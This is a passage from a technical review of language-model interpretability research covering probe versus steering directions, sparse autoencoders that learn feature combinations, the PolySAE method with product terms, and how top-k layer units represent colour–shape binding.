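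If toxic content has the direction *v*, the layer now has two directions for it, *v* for the current word and *Av* for the previous one. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the last word of each prompt, which is always a harmless function word. The probe learns *Av*, because only the previous word can be toxic, and it may detect toxicity very well. But if the model's next word depends mostly on the current word, subtracting *Av* will barely change the output. The most effective intervention would subtract both directions in different amounts, which the researcher would have to find by experiment.

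Later work confirms that detecting and steering often favour different directions, but it does not show that echoes are the reason. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. They started from the mean difference Δ, which is the average hidden state with the concept minus the average without it, and adjusted it for how widely examples of the same class vary:

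*w*<sub>λ</sub> ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)<sup>−1</sup>Δ.

The matrix Σ describes how activations vary within each class, *I* is the identity matrix, and a larger λ weakens the adjustment for this variation. Suppose a concept raises two activations by 1 each, so Δ is (1, 1), but their variances within each class are 1 and 4. With λ = 0, the direction is proportional to (1, 0.25), because a detector should give less weight to the noisier activation. The noise is not a reason to give that activation less weight when steering.

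Sadeghi and Becker compared the effects of steering that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. Ordinary variation within a class can produce this gap, so finding one is not enough to conclude that the network has duplicate features.

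*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studied how a two-billion-parameter Gemma model handles questions about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated real from invented names perfectly, but a direction that detected invented names was about 83 degrees from the direction that made the model decline to answer. One autoencoder feature was active for 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, yet multiplying it by up to 50 did not make the model decline more often. For a simpler behaviour, formatting computer-readable output, a single direction both detected and controlled the choice.

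Galeone and colleagues built two detectors of invented names that both worked almost perfectly yet were nearly perpendicular, and they conclude that the angle between directions cannot predict whether a behaviour is steerable. The wide angle may also arise because recognising an unknown name and deciding to decline are different things. They attribute the failure mainly to a competing mechanism that copies the name into the answer.

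Another explanation is that steering works best for concepts whose directions line up with those the model uses to choose its next word. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found this pattern across 24 families of concepts, where a measure of the alignment had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in five models. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes cases in which adding a direction that aligns with a concept reliably makes the model express the concept less. Echoes might contribute to some of these results, but to show this, a researcher would have to identify both copies of a concept and steer with each.

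### When autoencoders learn combinations

An autoencoder may also combine features that the network represents separately, since one "red square" feature can replace "red" and "square". This lowers the training penalty even if the penalty depends on the features' strengths rather than their number. If red and square have perpendicular directions of length 1, using them separately takes a total strength of 2, whereas a single feature along their diagonal needs only √2, or about 1.41.

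In toy experiments, autoencoders can learn combinations of features instead of the individual features. In one, every input combined one of two features from a first group with one of two from a second, like a colour with a shape, and a network compressed each input into a layer of two units. Each group had its own axis in this layer, but the autoencoders trained on it mostly learned the diagonals, which correspond to the four combinations. When three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature, the autoencoders recovered separate features more often, but not reliably.

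It is debatable whether the autoencoders made a mistake. In the simplest version, the two features in an input always had equal strength, so every activation lay on a diagonal and nothing in the data favoured the original axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that if two features always occur together, no training based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The experiment is also very small, and in a plane with two axes there is little for an autoencoder to find except the axes and the diagonals.

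*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that many autoencoder features in language models can be approximated as sparse mixtures of a smaller set of more basic features. We would expect this if some of the features were combinations, but it does not show whether the network itself uses those combinations or the autoencoder created them to reduce the number of active features. Likewise, the separate features for prepositions in scientific and poetic text could come from tensor-style binding or simply from training the autoencoder to keep few features active at once.

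Combined features do not seem to explain most of the changes that Bolik and colleagues saw when they added adjectives to nouns. If a "yellow shovel" feature had replaced "shovel", Matryoshka autoencoders should have lost fewer of the noun's features, because they aim to prevent specific features from displacing general ones, but their losses were much the same as those of other types. In middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active earlier in the model's processing of the same phrase, so the model may already have used them. In an artificial test with two independent features, by contrast, a wide enough autoencoder did activate roughly the union of the sets it activated for each feature alone.

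### Adding products to the autoencoder

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, tried to keep separate features while representing what they mean together. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructs an activation as *b* + *Az*, where *z* contains the strengths of the features, the columns of *A* are their directions and *b* is a constant. PolySAE finds *z* in the same way but adds products of two and three features to the reconstruction:

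*x̂* = *b* + *Az* + λ<sub>2</sub>*B*(*z* ⊗ *z*) + λ<sub>3</sub>Γ(*z* ⊗ *z* ⊗ *z*).

In PolySAE's main example, the features "star" and "coffee" each contribute their own direction, and their product adds a third direction for Starbucks. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, far too many for each to have independent weights. PolySAE therefore compresses the feature activations *z* into a small number of weighted sums, such as 64, and squares each sum. Squaring *z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>, for example, gives the product term 2*z*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> along with the two squares. In GPT-2 Small, the product terms add only about 3% to the number of parameters.

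Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE on four language models with up to two billion parameters, using three methods of enforcing sparsity. Its reconstruction error was similar to that of ordinary autoencoders. To test the features, they classified texts by categories such as language, topic and sentiment, using a single feature per category. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, rose by 0.7 to 12.3 percentage points, with an average gain of about 8. The distance between a feature's activations inside and outside a category was usually 2 to 10 times as large, but it also grows if all activations become larger.

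The strength of a learned interaction had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often its two features were active at the same position, so the products did not merely track co-occurrence. Koromilas and colleagues contrast this with 0.82 for the covariance of an ordinary autoencoder's features, but a high value is to be expected there because covariance measures joint activity almost by definition. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the stronger interactions, and about 12% scored above 0.9 for matching a meaning composed from the two features.

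An interaction in PolySAE can have a low correlation with co-occurrence without representing a binding, because PolySAE computes every product from the same list *z*. If red, blue, square and triangle are all active with strength 1, then "red × square" and "red × triangle" both equal 1, regardless of which shape is red. A red square beside a blue triangle therefore gives the same reconstruction as a blue square beside a red triangle. PolySAE could distinguish the two scenes only if *z* itself differed between them. None of the classification tasks tested this, since language, topic and sentiment do not depend on which features belong together.

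The steering experiment did not test the products themselves, because the researchers added only the directions of two PolySAE features and left out the direction of their product. For 27 composed meanings, this steering raised the intended word's rank among the model's predictions, and for 21 of them it worked better than steering with an ordinary autoencoder. For instance, adding "Canada" and "oil" led GPT-2 to name the Keystone XL pipeline. The results suggest that training with products improves the individual features.

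### Reading the units of a top-k layer

The active units of a top-k layer already form a short list, so a researcher can read it without training an autoencoder. As Shi and colleagues point out, a feature that people can describe well need not be one that the network uses, and in a top-k layer this is easier to check because the researcher can switch the unit off. How many units there are to read, and whether they reveal the pairing, depends on the code. For scenes with up to ten objects, 100 colours and 100 shapes, the options are:

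| Code | Units to interpret | Does the list show which colour goes with which shape? |
|---|---|---|
| Factorised | 200 | No |
| Factorised, with a copy for each of ten objects | 2,000 | Yes, if each object keeps to its own copy |
| Conjunctive | 10,000 | Yes |

The copies in the middle row are echo units. Merging the ten that mean "red" would shorten the catalogue but discard the pairing, because "red" and "square" are linked by belonging to the copy for the same object. Each unit in the catalogue would therefore need two labels, one for the concept and one for the object or role.

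Conjunctive units reduce the ambiguity more directly, but even the 8,192-unit layers in *Sparse Transformer* could not give each of the 10,000 combinations its own unit. A trained layer is more likely to have conjunctive units for some combinations and separate units for the rest, and then the inactive units matter too. In the earlier example with a fifth unit for red squares, a scene with a red triangle and a blue square activates only "red", "blue", "square" and "triangle". A reader who sees only this list can't tell which color goes with which shape without also knowing that the layer has a "red square" unit and that it is off.
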